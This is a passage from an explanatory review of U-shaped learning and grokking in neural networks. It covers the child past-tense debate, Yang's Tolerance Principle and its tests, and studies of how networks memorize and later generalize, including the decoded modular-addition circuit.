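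In a simple version of their example, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each also has one property of its own, which for the canary is flying. The strengths of the relevant patterns are 2.65 for what all four items share, 1.73 for animals against plants, and 1 for the canary against the salmon. With a0 = 0.01, the network's output for "a salmon can fly", where 0 is correct and 1 means a definite yes, changes as follows.

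| Time | From what all four share | From animals against plants | From canary against salmon | Output for "a salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.2τ | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| 2τ | 0.25 | 0.21 | −0.18 | 0.28 |
| 3τ | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| 5τ | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

For a while the network hardly distinguishes salmon from canaries. Because canaries fly, it gets worse at predicting whether salmon do, even though the training data never change. This happens because gradient descent reduces the total error over all facts, and the quickest way to do that is to learn what animals have in common.

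Saxe and colleagues prove that a network without a hidden layer never makes such errors if the items share no input. The two-weight model of the past tense also has no hidden layer, but all its verbs use the shared weight, so it regularizes irregular verbs for a while even when all 25 verbs are present from the start. A network can therefore overgeneralize either because its patterns mature at different times or because its inputs overlap. Real verbs do overlap; "sing" and "ring", for example, share most of their sounds.

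In the salmon example, the network is right at the start only because its weights are near zero and it outputs "no" for every property, including whether a canary can fly. This matters for the dispute about children, because a child who says "went" has already learned something. The theory also allows the network to learn its early correct answers, if the contributions alternate in direction. Suppose most of the animals in the training data are fish. The animal pattern would first push the network towards the correct answer that a penguin can swim, the bird pattern would push it back, and a pattern specific to penguins would finally correct it. "Went" seems to have no equivalent of the first pattern, because no broad regularity among English verbs favours that form.

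The assumption of equal frequency is also a problem because it excludes the head start that "went" gets from being so common.

The same paper derives a threshold below which a network cannot learn a category at all. Suppose the members of a category have each of its typical features with probability p, and every other combination of item and feature occurs with probability q. The network can pick the category out of the noise only if

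(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × (members × features) / √(all items × all features)

is greater than 1. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor is 1. In a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, the network could then learn a category of 40 items with 40 typical features, but not one of 30 items with 40. Just above the threshold it learns the category poorly, and it does better as the value rises. The mathematics thus produces a sharp lower limit without all-or-none learning above it.

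### A dip without any change in the data

Sabatelli's wave-tracing experiment, published in September 2026, trained a nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 128 units on 256 points for 1,200 passes. Sabatelli repeated each version with 20 random starts. The regular curve was sin(2πx) for x between 0 and 1, and the exceptions lay between 0.55 and 0.70, where the correct value was 0.8 above the curve. Because the regular and correct values are both known at every point, one can see the direction of any error. Sabatelli subtracted the regular curve from the network's output in the middle of the exceptional stretch and called the average difference the exception offset. An offset of 0 means that the output there follows the regular curve, and 0.8 means that it matches the exceptions.

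On this scale, the network fell from about 0.65 to 0.43 before recovering. Sabatelli also varied the share of exceptions in the training data. When exceptions made up 2.5% of the data, the dip was about 0.5 deep. It became shallower as exceptions became more common, and was close to zero at 40%.

This result is relevant to Pinker and Prince's objection that the dip in the 1986 simulation came from a change in the list of verbs. In Sabatelli's experiment, the mix of examples stayed fixed, and so did the network's size, which changed in Westermann's. A network's answers to exceptions can therefore get worse and then recover without any outside change.

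One likely cause is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn slowly varying parts of a function before rapidly varying ones. The sine wave rises and falls once over the whole range, while the exceptions form a narrow block with sharp edges. A network that fits slow changes first would initially fit the wave across the whole range, including the block, and fit the block's exceptions later. As Sabatelli notes, spectral bias alone would lead the network to learn the regular points first and the exceptions afterwards, with no early success on the exceptions.

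The network may succeed early simply because the right answers in the middle of the exceptional stretch are close to zero. The sine wave averages −0.70 there, so the right answer averages about 0.10. A network that outputs zero everywhere would therefore have an exception offset of 0.70 without having learned anything. Sabatelli also tried three other regular curves. An output of zero would give offsets of 0.89 and 0.69 for the two that produced a dip, and −0.48 for the one that didn't. With that last curve, the network would pass through the regular answer on its way up to the exceptional one.

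Other details fit this explanation. Early in training, the error on exceptions fell by a factor of only 1.5 to 2. Simply shifting the network's output from zero to 0.12, the average of all the correct answers, would reduce that error by a factor of 1.4. When exceptions made up 2.5% of the data, the network had about six of them to learn from, yet its offset went above 0.5 early on. It seems unlikely that the network learned so much from six examples so quickly.

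Sabatelli does not explain why one regular curve produces a dip and another does not. The reason may be where the exceptions lie relative to zero. Shifting them down by 0.8 instead of up would test this, because a network that starts near zero would then be far from the correct answer. If the dip disappeared, that would suggest that the left arm of this curve, like the salmon's, comes from a starting state that happens to be right.

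The task also leaves out much of what makes "went" difficult. The exceptions are all neighbours and take the same shift, so they are more like "sing, sang" and similar verbs than "go, went". The output is also a number that can fall between the two answers, while a child has to say one form or the other. If each output were scored as the nearer form, an offset of 0.43 would still count as correct, because it is slightly closer to 0.8 than to 0. Only the deeper dips that occur when exceptions are rare would count as errors like "goed".

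It is also unclear what share of exceptions corresponds to English. Counting every occurrence, about three quarters of the verbs that adults said to Adam, Eve and Sarah were irregular, which on Sabatelli's scale would predict no dip. If each different verb counts once, irregular verbs are a small minority and the scale would predict a dip. Counting every occurrence seems more appropriate because a network trained on ordinary speech learns from each one, although any single irregular verb other than the most common ones is still rare.

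### Double descent

Sabatelli suggests a possible connection with double descent, in which a model's error on test data falls, rises and falls again as the model gains parameters. The error peaks roughly when the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. At that size, there is almost only one way to fit the data, and it may require extreme parameter values. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find one with small parameter values, which usually generalizes better.

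Similar curves can appear as training continues or as the amount of training data grows. *Double descent in human learning* (2023) compares the curves that appear with more data to the way children learn past tenses. In this analogy, a young child has plenty of memory and knows few verbs, so the child memorizes each one. After learning more verbs, the child picks up a rule but applies it too widely, and after still more, the child arrives at a correct system.

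Double descent differs from U-shaped learning in which items get worse, as the same essay acknowledges. In double descent, performance worsens across the whole test, while a child who starts saying "goed" keeps improving on regular verbs. The salmon error also arises without a change in the number of parameters or examples. Double descent therefore probably does not cause children's errors, though it does show that a dip in accuracy can have more than one cause.

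### How many exceptions a rule can have

Plunkett and Marchman proposed that children begin to overregularize once they know a critical mass of verbs, but they did not specify how many verbs that takes. The linguist Charles Yang has proposed a formula for the threshold, which he calls the Tolerance Principle. A rule that could apply to N words is productive, meaning that speakers extend it to new words, if it has no more than N / ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm.

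Yang's *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle* derives the formula from the time it takes to find a word in memory. Suppose a speaker knows N verbs and has no rule. The speaker searches a list of past tenses, starting with the most frequent, so finding the verb in position i takes i steps. Yang assumes Zipf's law, under which the second most frequent word is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. The chance of needing the verb in position i is then 1/(i·H), where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. Each position contributes i × 1/(i·H) = 1/H to the average, so an average search takes N/H steps.

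With a rule, the list contains only the e exceptions. The speaker applies the rule after checking the whole list and not finding the verb, so a regular verb always costs e steps. An exception costs e/H′ on average, where H′ is the same sum up to 1/e. Yang weights the two costs by the number of verbs of each kind, which gives

(e/N)·(e/H′) + (1 − e/N)·e.

The learner adopts the rule when this cost is less than N/H. For large N, H is close to ln N, and the two costs are equal when e is about N / ln N.

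For nine words, the formula gives 9 / ln 9, or about 4.1, so a rule can have at most four exceptions. The full equation gives the same limit. Searching a list of all nine words takes 3.18 steps on average.

| Exceptions among nine words | Average steps with a rule | Faster than listing all nine? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.55 | Yes |
| 4 | 3.08 | Yes |
| 5 | 3.44 | No |
| 6 | 3.63 | No |

Yang is puzzled that the formula works at N = 9, because replacing ln N with the exact sum H gives 9/2.83, which would allow only three exceptions. But this substitutes H into a formula that Yang had already simplified. Solving the original equation gives four exceptions, so there is no discrepancy at N = 9.

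The permitted share of exceptions shrinks as vocabulary grows, from four in 10 words to 144 in 1,000. In five million words of speech to children, Yang counted 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 were irregular. The formula allows 147 exceptions, so the -ed rule qualifies. Of the eight verbs ending in -ing, such as "ring" and "bring", only three change to -ang. The other five are exceptions to an -ang rule, and the formula allows only three. This is consistent with Berko's finding that children hardly ever say "bang" as the past tense of "bing".

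On this account, a child who has too few regular verbs learns each one separately, and the errors start abruptly once the proportion of regular verbs passes the threshold. But the principle does not explain why a child who has already said "went" would later say "goed", because the speaker in Yang's model checks a list of exceptions before applying the rule. To explain that error, one also has to assume that memory sometimes fails, as Marcus and colleagues did.

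The principle explains some other errors more fully, because a rule can also cross back over the threshold as vocabulary grows. Young children say things like "I said them no", on the model of "I gave them toys". Among the 40 most frequent verbs that express giving someone something, Yang finds 30 that allow this pattern and 10 that do not, just within the limit of 11. Among the top 50, there are 16 exceptions, which exceeds the limit of 13. A child would therefore overuse the pattern at first and stop after learning more verbs. The -ed rule never crosses back, so children must stop saying "goed" for some other reason.

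### Tests with children

Schuler, Yang and Newport (2016), in *Testing the Tolerance Principle*, taught 15 children, aged five to eight, an invented language with nine nouns. For one group, five nouns formed the plural by adding "ka" and the other four each had its own marker. For the other group, three nouns took "ka" and six were exceptions. The children heard 72 sentences with pictures and repeated each one. They then had to give the plurals of six new nouns.

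When the language had four exceptions, children added "ka" to the new nouns 91.7% of the time, and six of the seven children did so every time. When it had six exceptions, children added "ka" 16.9% of the time, and only one of the eight did so every time. Adults differed much less between the two versions, using "ka" 65% and 51.7% of the time. These rates were close to the share of plural sentences in which they had heard the marker, 75% and 58.3%.

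The difference between the two groups of children is striking, but it is weak evidence for this particular formula. A child who simply extended the majority pattern would behave in the same way, since five out of nine is a majority and three out of nine is not.

Shi and Emond (2023), in *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, ran a more precise test with 14-month-olds. The infants heard 16 short sentences, most of which followed a word-order rule. For 16 sentences, the formula allows 5.77 exceptions. The infants learned the rule from 11 regular sentences and five exceptions, but not from 10 and six, although both sets had a regular majority. They did about as well with five exceptions as with none. These results are the best evidence for the exact threshold, and they also support Yang's claim that a rule is either productive or not.

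The evidence is less favourable to the claim that only the number of different words matters. *Type and Token Frequency Jointly Drive Learning of Morphology* (Jarosz, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with invented plurals, in which adults generalized a pattern more readily when more words followed it and also when those words occurred more often. Yang responded to earlier work of this kind by arguing that adults match frequencies while children look for rules. If he is right, experiments with adults cannot support the principle either.

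Recordings of children support the Tolerance Principle less than the experiments do. Ma, Chodorow and Valian (2022), in *Intolerant Data*, counted the verbs that eight children had used up to the recording with their first overregularization. The rule should have been productive by then, but seven of the children had used more irregular verbs than the principle allows. Adam had used 306 verbs, 62 of them irregular, and his limit was 53. Eve had used 93, 36 of them irregular, and her limit was 20. Only Peter was under his limit of 70, with 67 irregular verbs out of 424.

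Yang attributes excesses like these to incomplete recordings. This explanation is somewhat plausible, because most irregular verbs are common and most regular verbs are rarer, so a small sample misses more of the regular ones. Adam would fall under the limit if the recordings had missed about 60 regular verbs, which seems quite possible. Eve would fall under it only if they had missed about 96, which is more than the total number of verbs recorded for her.

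### Problems with the derivation

Several linguists have objected that the brain does not search through words one at a time. Yang replies that a parallel brain can still produce serial behaviour, as when someone recites the digits of π. Yang adds that a word's frequency rank predicts recognition speed better than its frequency does. The second point supports a ranked list, although other kinds of memory could presumably produce the same relation.

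Ma and colleagues found a problem within the model itself. Its result depends on which verbs are regular as well as on how many. In their example, seven of ten verbs are exceptions, well over the limit of four. A list of all ten takes 3.42 steps on average. By their calculation, a rule takes 3.29 steps if the regular verbs rank second, fifth and sixth in frequency, and 3.77 if they are the three rarest.

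Their calculation seems to contain an error. It multiplies each exception's share of all uses by the share of verbs that are exceptions, which discounts the exceptions twice. Weighting every verb by how often it occurs changes the two figures to 3.78 and 3.20, so the rule saves time when the regular verbs are rare but not when they are common. The main objection still holds, however. If the rarest of ten verbs is the only regular one, reaching it takes ten steps if it is listed and nine by "rule", so a learner who cared only about speed would adopt a rule for a single verb.

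Schuler and colleagues' experiment raises the same problem. They made the regular nouns the most frequent, so a child using the rule would reach the most common words only after checking all the exceptions. Under an exact Zipf distribution, the rule would take 3.68 steps on average and the plain list 3.18. Yang acknowledges that the children adopted the rule even though it was slower. The infants heard every sentence equally often, which violates the assumption of Zipf's law. In both studies the formula predicted the behaviour, but the reasoning behind the formula did not apply. Yang calls the principle "unreasonably, and puzzlingly, effective" and does not claim to know how the brain would implement it.

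Researchers also have some freedom in choosing which words a rule covers. None of the German plural endings comes near the threshold across all nouns together. Yang therefore proposes that children divide nouns by gender and the sound of the final syllable, then apply the formula within each group. The common endings then qualify in their own groups, and -s, which has no group of its own, becomes the default. Yang requires independent evidence that children can make these divisions, and cites studies showing that German children know the genders of nouns before they master plurals. Without that requirement, researchers could probably find a division under which almost any ending counts as productive. The linguist Hans-Olav Enger objected that a pattern's productivity does not depend only on how many words follow it. Yang (2023) replied that neither he nor the many others who use the principle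 had ever said it did.

### Does the threshold apply to networks?

Standard neural networks have no equivalent of Yang's ordered list, so there is little reason to expect the same threshold in them. The two-weight model starts to inflect new verbs regularly as soon as regular verbs outnumber irregular ones, which is a much lower threshold than Yang's.

Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, tested the principle on BabyBERTa, one of the small language models that Haga and colleagues had used. They trained a separate copy from scratch for each combination of training-set size and share of exceptions. In the first experiment, each sentence had three invented words followed by the same three in a different order. The repetition swapped the first two words in regular sentences and the last two in exceptions. The test used new words and checked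 whether the model assigned a higher probability to the regular order than to an order that never appeared in training.

Accuracy declined gradually as the share of exceptions rose, and the researchers found no significant jump at N / ln N. Many models did well with far more exceptions than the formula allows. Repetition also mattered, which Yang's principle rules out. Models that went through 4,000 sentences ten times scored about as well as those that went through 10,000 sentences four times. With only four passes through 4,000 sentences, models learned nothing, whereas Shi and Emond's infants had needed only 16 sentences.

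The first experiment does not fully test productivity. A model that rated both trained orders equally would still rate the regular one above an order absent from its training, so it could get a high score without treating either as the rule. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues avoided this problem by using strings of 16 binary digits, which began with 1 if they were regular and 0 if they were exceptions. The model now had to choose between the majority pattern and the minority one. Accuracy again fell gradually, with no significant drop at the threshold.

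These results are good evidence that the formula does not describe how BabyBERTa learns, but they are less directly comparable to the results from children. The children in Schuler and colleagues' experiment had to produce a plural and could choose among several markers or use none. BabyBERTa only had to rank two strings, which it could do by preferring the more common pattern. The digits after the first were also random, so the model could identify the exceptions only by memorizing them. A closer test would train the model on the nine nouns and their markers, check that it had learned the exceptions, and then measure how much probability it assigned to "ka" after a new noun.

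## Grokking: learning the rule long after memorizing the examples

Grokking, the delayed generalization that Power and colleagues reported in 2022, matters for the dispute about rules because researchers have since worked out what some grokking networks compute. They can watch a general procedure form inside a network that has already memorized the individual answers.

Power and colleagues used tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 makes 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The best-known run, which had a delay of almost a million steps, trained the network on half of the division table modulo 97. The network showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000.

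The delay depends on how much of the table the network trains on. Power and colleagues tested this with a table showing how reorderings of five objects combine. When networks trained on 25% to 30% of the entries, each 1% cut in the data raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With much more data, the delay mostly disappeared and the two accuracy curves rose together.

Grokking is not a U-shaped curve, because in the standard case accuracy on the training examples climbs to 100% and never dips. No item goes from right to wrong the way "went" does when a child starts saying "goed". The held-out loss does get worse for a while, rising from about step 100 to step 100,000 in the division run, presumably because the network grew more confident in answers that had been wrong from the start.

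### A network that adds with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and then reverse-engineered it. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It fitted these quickly but generalized to the rest only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

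The decoded network adds by rotation, which is easier to follow with a small modulus such as 7. If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced equally around a circle, 5 lies five sevenths of the way round and 4 lies four sevenths. Adding the two angles gives nine sevenths of a turn, which ends at the same point as two sevenths, the position of 2. To add a and b, the network gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is 2π/7. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 7, which for 5 and 4 happens only at c = 2.

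With this one wave, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 still score 0.62, so the network uses several waves at once. Doubling or tripling w moves the numbers round the circle two or three times as fast, which brings different wrong answers close to the right one.

| Answer to 5 + 4 | w = 2π/7 | w = 4π/7 | w = 6π/7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
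| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer gets the same three values in some order, and they add up to −0.5. Modulo 113, the slowest wave alone would give the nearest wrong answers 0.998, barely less than the 1 it would give the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' network used five of the 56 available frequencies. If those five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

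To add the angles, the network multiplies sines and cosines, using an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

The first weights turn each number into sines and cosines, the middle of the network multiplies these together, and the output weights compare the result with each possible answer c.

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. Few other claims that a network "has a rule" rest on evidence about the mechanism as well as the answers.

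The procedure doesn't fit either side's idea of a rule very well. It works for any pair of numbers in the table, as a rule would, but it consists of continuous quantities that the network multiplies and adds. It also applies more narrowly than the rule in the dual-route account. All 113 symbols appeared in training, and the held-out examples were new pairs of those symbols. Berko's children had to inflect words they had never heard, whereas this network would have no position on its circles for a 114th symbol.

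### What happens during the delay

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they defined two measures of the network's progress at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when the network's output keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the wave procedure becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the output lacks those frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises once the network depends on the waves.

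| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The ordinary curves stay flat for 8,000 epochs while the network builds its circuit. The sudden improvement comes afterwards, in the cleanup phase, when the memorized answers fade. Those answers help with the training pairs but add arbitrary scores to all the other pairs, and these can outweigh the correct score from the waves. The network gets a held-out pair right once the correct score exceeds the largest wrong one. If the correct score grows steadily while the wrong one shrinks steadily, thousands of answers can flip at about the same time without any sudden change inside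 the network.

A network can learn most of a rule before tests on new items reveal it. Something similar could be true of a child who still says only "went" and "came", but researchers have no equivalent of restricted loss for measuring this in children.

The measures can be calculated only after training, because they depend on the frequencies that the finished network uses, which vary with the random starting weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not use their measures to predict when the change would come.

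### Why the memorized answers fade

Nanda and colleagues linked the cleanup to weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight therefore shrinks toward zero unless it keeps lowering the loss. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed this into a predictive theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*.

Varma and colleagues suppose that the network contains a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, both of which get the training examples right. Training continues after that because the loss still falls as the network becomes more confident, which requires larger output scores. Larger scores generally require larger weights, but weight decay pushes weights down. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. Training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and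 weakens the other. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network will memorize first and generalize later.

To check that these conditions are enough, they simulated the two circuits as fixed lookup tables and let gradient descent adjust only the strength of each table's contribution to the output. Each strength was a product of two numbers, as in Saxe and colleagues' linear network, where this arrangement delayed the learning of weaker patterns. The generalizing table's strength began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, and it then became the stronger of the two. The delay disappeared when both tables learned equally fast, and the generalizing table's strength never grew when that table was the less efficient one.

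A memorizing circuit has to store something for each new example, whereas a circuit that computes the sum already covers it. The theory therefore predicts that memorizing needs smaller weights than computing the sum when the number of examples is below some critical point. Varma and colleagues tested the premise with networks that could only memorize, because their training labels were random, and with networks whose output came almost entirely from the wave procedure. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, and the others did not, although the results varied a lot between runs.

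If a critical size exists, a network that has already generalized should lose the ability when it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the entire table modulo 113, then continued with subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 100% to almost zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. With 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks ended at about 70%. They called this "ungrokking". The drop came at the same subset size whether weight decay was strong or weak. The theory predicts this because decay of any strength should favour the more efficient circuit. The success of this unobvious prediction is the best reason to take the theory seriously.

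The drop in accuracy resembles the left arm of a U, because the networks had trained on the pairs they later got wrong. But it came after the experimenters changed the training data, which is also what Pinker and Prince objected to in the 1986 simulation. Li and Sreedhar's language model lost its pronoun rule without such a change.

Varma and colleagues also predicted that networks trained on datasets near the critical size might generalize only partly. Examples were hard to find, but at least six of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs ended that way, including one that settled at 83%. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% with roughly 2,000 pairs. In the other experiment, networks fell to that level with fewer than half as many pairs. The critical size therefore depends on the network's starting weights, and Varma and colleagues concede that it is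 "an oversimplified concept".

### Exceptions that the rule overrides

Every entry in these tables follows the rule, so none is an exception like "went". In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) created exceptions by replacing some of the answers in the training data with random numbers. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on half of the addition table modulo 97, about 4,700 pairs, and randomized the answers to 35% of them. To fit this data, the network had to give the correct sum for most pairs and a particular wrong answer for about 1,650 others.

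What it did with the exceptions depended on the strength of weight decay.

| Weight decay | Accuracy on training data, wrong answers included | Accuracy on held-out sums | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Kept |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% | Partly kept |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | Overridden |
| 20 | Chance by the end | Chance by the end | Lost, along with the rule |

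In the third row, the network gives the true sum for pairs that it saw only with wrong labels during training. It is applying the regular pattern to items that its training data marked as exceptions, which is the closest thing to "goed" in research on grokking.

The order of events is similar too. When weight decay is strong enough, the network first learns the rule while still giving the exceptional answers, so accuracy is high on both the training data and the held-out sums. Accuracy on the training data then drops abruptly from 100% to about 65%, the share of labels that are correct. Accuracy on the exceptions alone starts high, falls and does not recover, so it follows only the first two parts of a U.

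A likely reason is that the exceptions in this experiment are all rare. Each wrong answer appears once per pass, like every other example, while children hear "went" all the time and keep hearing it after they start to say "goed". A follow-up experiment could easily repeat some of the wrong answers a hundred times as often and test whether the network retains them through the drop or relearns them afterward.

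Doshi and colleagues also looked at how strongly the network favoured each possible answer to an altered pair. The wrong label and the true sum stood out. Without weight decay the wrong label scored higher, with moderate decay the two scored about the same, and with strong decay the true sum scored much higher. This resembles the competition between "came" and "comed" in Maratsos's account of children. The result shows that such competition can occur in a network, but it does not show that it occurs in children.

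The hidden units turned out to be divided between the two jobs. Units that take part in the wave procedure respond to a single frequency, and units that store individual answers respond to a jumble of them. Doshi and colleagues measured this with a number from physics, the inverse participation ratio. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the strengths of the different frequencies in a unit's weights, the ratio is

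(u₁⁴ + u₂⁴ + ...) / (u₁² + u₂² + ...)².

The inverse participation ratio measures how concentrated a unit's weights are on a few frequencies. It equals 1 for a single frequency and 1/97 when all 97 components are equally strong. In the network that kept its exceptions, most units fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios. When Doshi and colleagues deleted units starting with the lowest ratios, the network lost the exceptions and kept the rule. When they started with the highest, the network lost the rule and kept the exceptions for longer.

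McClelland and Patterson had argued that a single network should have no separate part to lose, but this one does. It began as a uniform set of units and developed something like two routes during training. Defenders of the single-network account can reply that these exceptions are unusually arbitrary. "Kept" shares most of its sounds with "keep" and ends like a regular verb, so a network can reuse much of what it knows about regular verbs, whereas a random wrong sum shares nothing with the right one. Exceptions probably need more separate storage the more arbitrary they are.

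Doshi and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with Varma and colleagues' finding that the strength of weight decay makes no difference, but the two experiments involve different choices. In a table without exceptions, memorizing and computing give the same answers, so all that matters is which method needs smaller weights. A random wrong answer, however, can only be memorized. The network keeps it if this reduces the loss by more than it increases the weight-decay penalty, and stronger decay makes that penalty larger. Even without weight decay, Doshi and colleagues' networks overrode some of the exceptions when they trained on a large share of the table.

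The main pattern held for transformers and for a network that classifies handwritten digits, as long as weight decay was neither too weak nor too strong.

### Delay without weight decay

Varma and colleagues' theory depends on weight decay, but grokking can happen without it, as it did in Power and colleagues' best-known run. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, and speculate that gradient descent has its own, weaker tendency towards efficient circuits.

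Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed a different cause. A network with very large outputs, or very large starting weights, can fit its training data by changing each weight only slightly. Its output is then close to

f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀),

where x is the input, w₀ the starting weights, w the current ones, and ∇f(w₀, x) the list of how much the output changes with each weight. That list stays fixed, so the hidden units go on responding to much the same random features as at the start, and the network merely learns how to combine them. Researchers call this lazy training. In rich training, the hidden units themselves change to suit the task. On this account, grokking occurs when a network first fits its data lazily, with features that do not generalize, and learns better ones later.

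Kumar and colleagues gave an example in which the right output depends on the square of one combination of the D inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalize, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100. A lazy network can fit a few thousand examples without generalizing, and it starts to generalize once its features improve. With unlimited data there would be no grokking, because the training and held-out losses would fall together.

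The weights in this example grew overall while the network was grokking, although theories based on weight decay predict that they should shrink. Kumar and colleagues could also lengthen or remove the delay by scaling the network's output up or down, even on the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had decoded. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had earlier produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, by controlling the size of the weights. Kumar and colleagues' account also explains this result, because large starting weights make training lazy.

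Varma and colleagues' theory explains why the network eventually settles on the general solution, while Kumar and colleagues' theory explains why it starts with a poor one. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, found some support for both sides of the earlier argument about weight size. Partway through training, they increased the size of each training step relative to the weights. This sped up changes in the network's features and could trigger grokking at a time they chose.

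### A proof, and a calculated destination

Until recently, nobody had proved the full grokking sequence, in which a learner fits its data early, generalizes badly for a long time and then generalizes well. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analysed a fast phase that fits the data and a slow drift that follows, but did not prove that the learner generalizes badly after the first phase and well after the second. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved the full sequence for ridge regression, a standard statistical method that amounts to a linear model with weight decay.

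The model has more weights than training examples. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the data determine the weights in only 100 directions, and gradient descent corrects those quickly. The training data have no effect in the other 900 directions, so the random starting values remain there and cause errors on new inputs. Only weight decay shrinks these values, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, they take about 6,900 steps to halve.

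For a model of this size, Xu and colleagues' formulas predict that the training error falls below 0.01 within roughly 1,500 steps, while the error on new inputs stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000 steps. The delay grows in proportion to 1/λ, so with weight decay ten times weaker, the error on new inputs stays above 0.01 for at least 120,000 steps. In experiments, two-layer neural networks responded to changes in these settings in much the same way.

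The proof shows that a long delay can occur without a circuit or a sudden discovery. This model's features are fixed and only the noise shrinks during the delay, so nothing in it corresponds to the wave procedure. This resembles Nanda and colleagues' cleanup phase without the circuit formation before it. Xu and colleagues say that a proof for the change from lazy to rich training is still missing. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), which analyses grokking with and without weight decay, warns that "similar learning curves can conceal different reasons for their separation".

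Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, studied networks that do have to find a structure, and worked out that structure before training began. The main task was to learn the table for combining any two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings, so the input has 120 dimensions. They used the table's symmetry to calculate a set of 16 dimensions that would be enough to solve the task. Twenty ordinary networks fitted the training data by step 400 and generalized at a median of 64,050 steps. When Jeong and colleagues confined the networks to those 16 dimensions, the median fell to 150 steps.

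Ordinary networks moved towards the same 16 dimensions without intervention. At the start, about 13% of the weights that represent the input lay in those dimensions, as expected by chance, and by the end the median was 90.5%. Pushing the weights in that direction during training made the networks generalize sooner, while an equally large push in a random direction hardly helped. In these tasks, then, the delay is the time the network takes to find a suitable way to represent its input. There are two equally good sets of 16 dimensions, and the theory does not determine which one a network will find. The calculation relies on a symmetry that the whole table obeys, and the English past tense has no comparable symmetry.

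### How far the finding extends

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking occurs mostly in laboratory settings. It appears mainly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. On other kinds of data, researchers have usually had to inflate the starting weights to produce it. The curve also looks much less striking when researchers plot loss instead of accuracy. They conclude that grokking is no practical concern for people who train the most advanced models and that explaining it for its own sake is like solving a puzzle, but they think it remains useful for testing broader theories of how networks learn.

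The long delay takes some effort to produce and is easy to remove, but a milder version may be more common. For example, networks trained on sentences can keep improving on unfamiliar sentence structures after their ordinary test scores have levelled off. Doshi and colleagues' results on exceptions do not depend on a long delay, since they trained their networks for only 2,000 steps.

A network that learns an arithmetic table trains on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, so there is a long period when it has memorized them all but does not generalize to new ones. Large language models train on most of their text only once or a few times and have no such period, so a sudden improvement during their training needs a different explanation.

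## Sudden formation of circuits in language models

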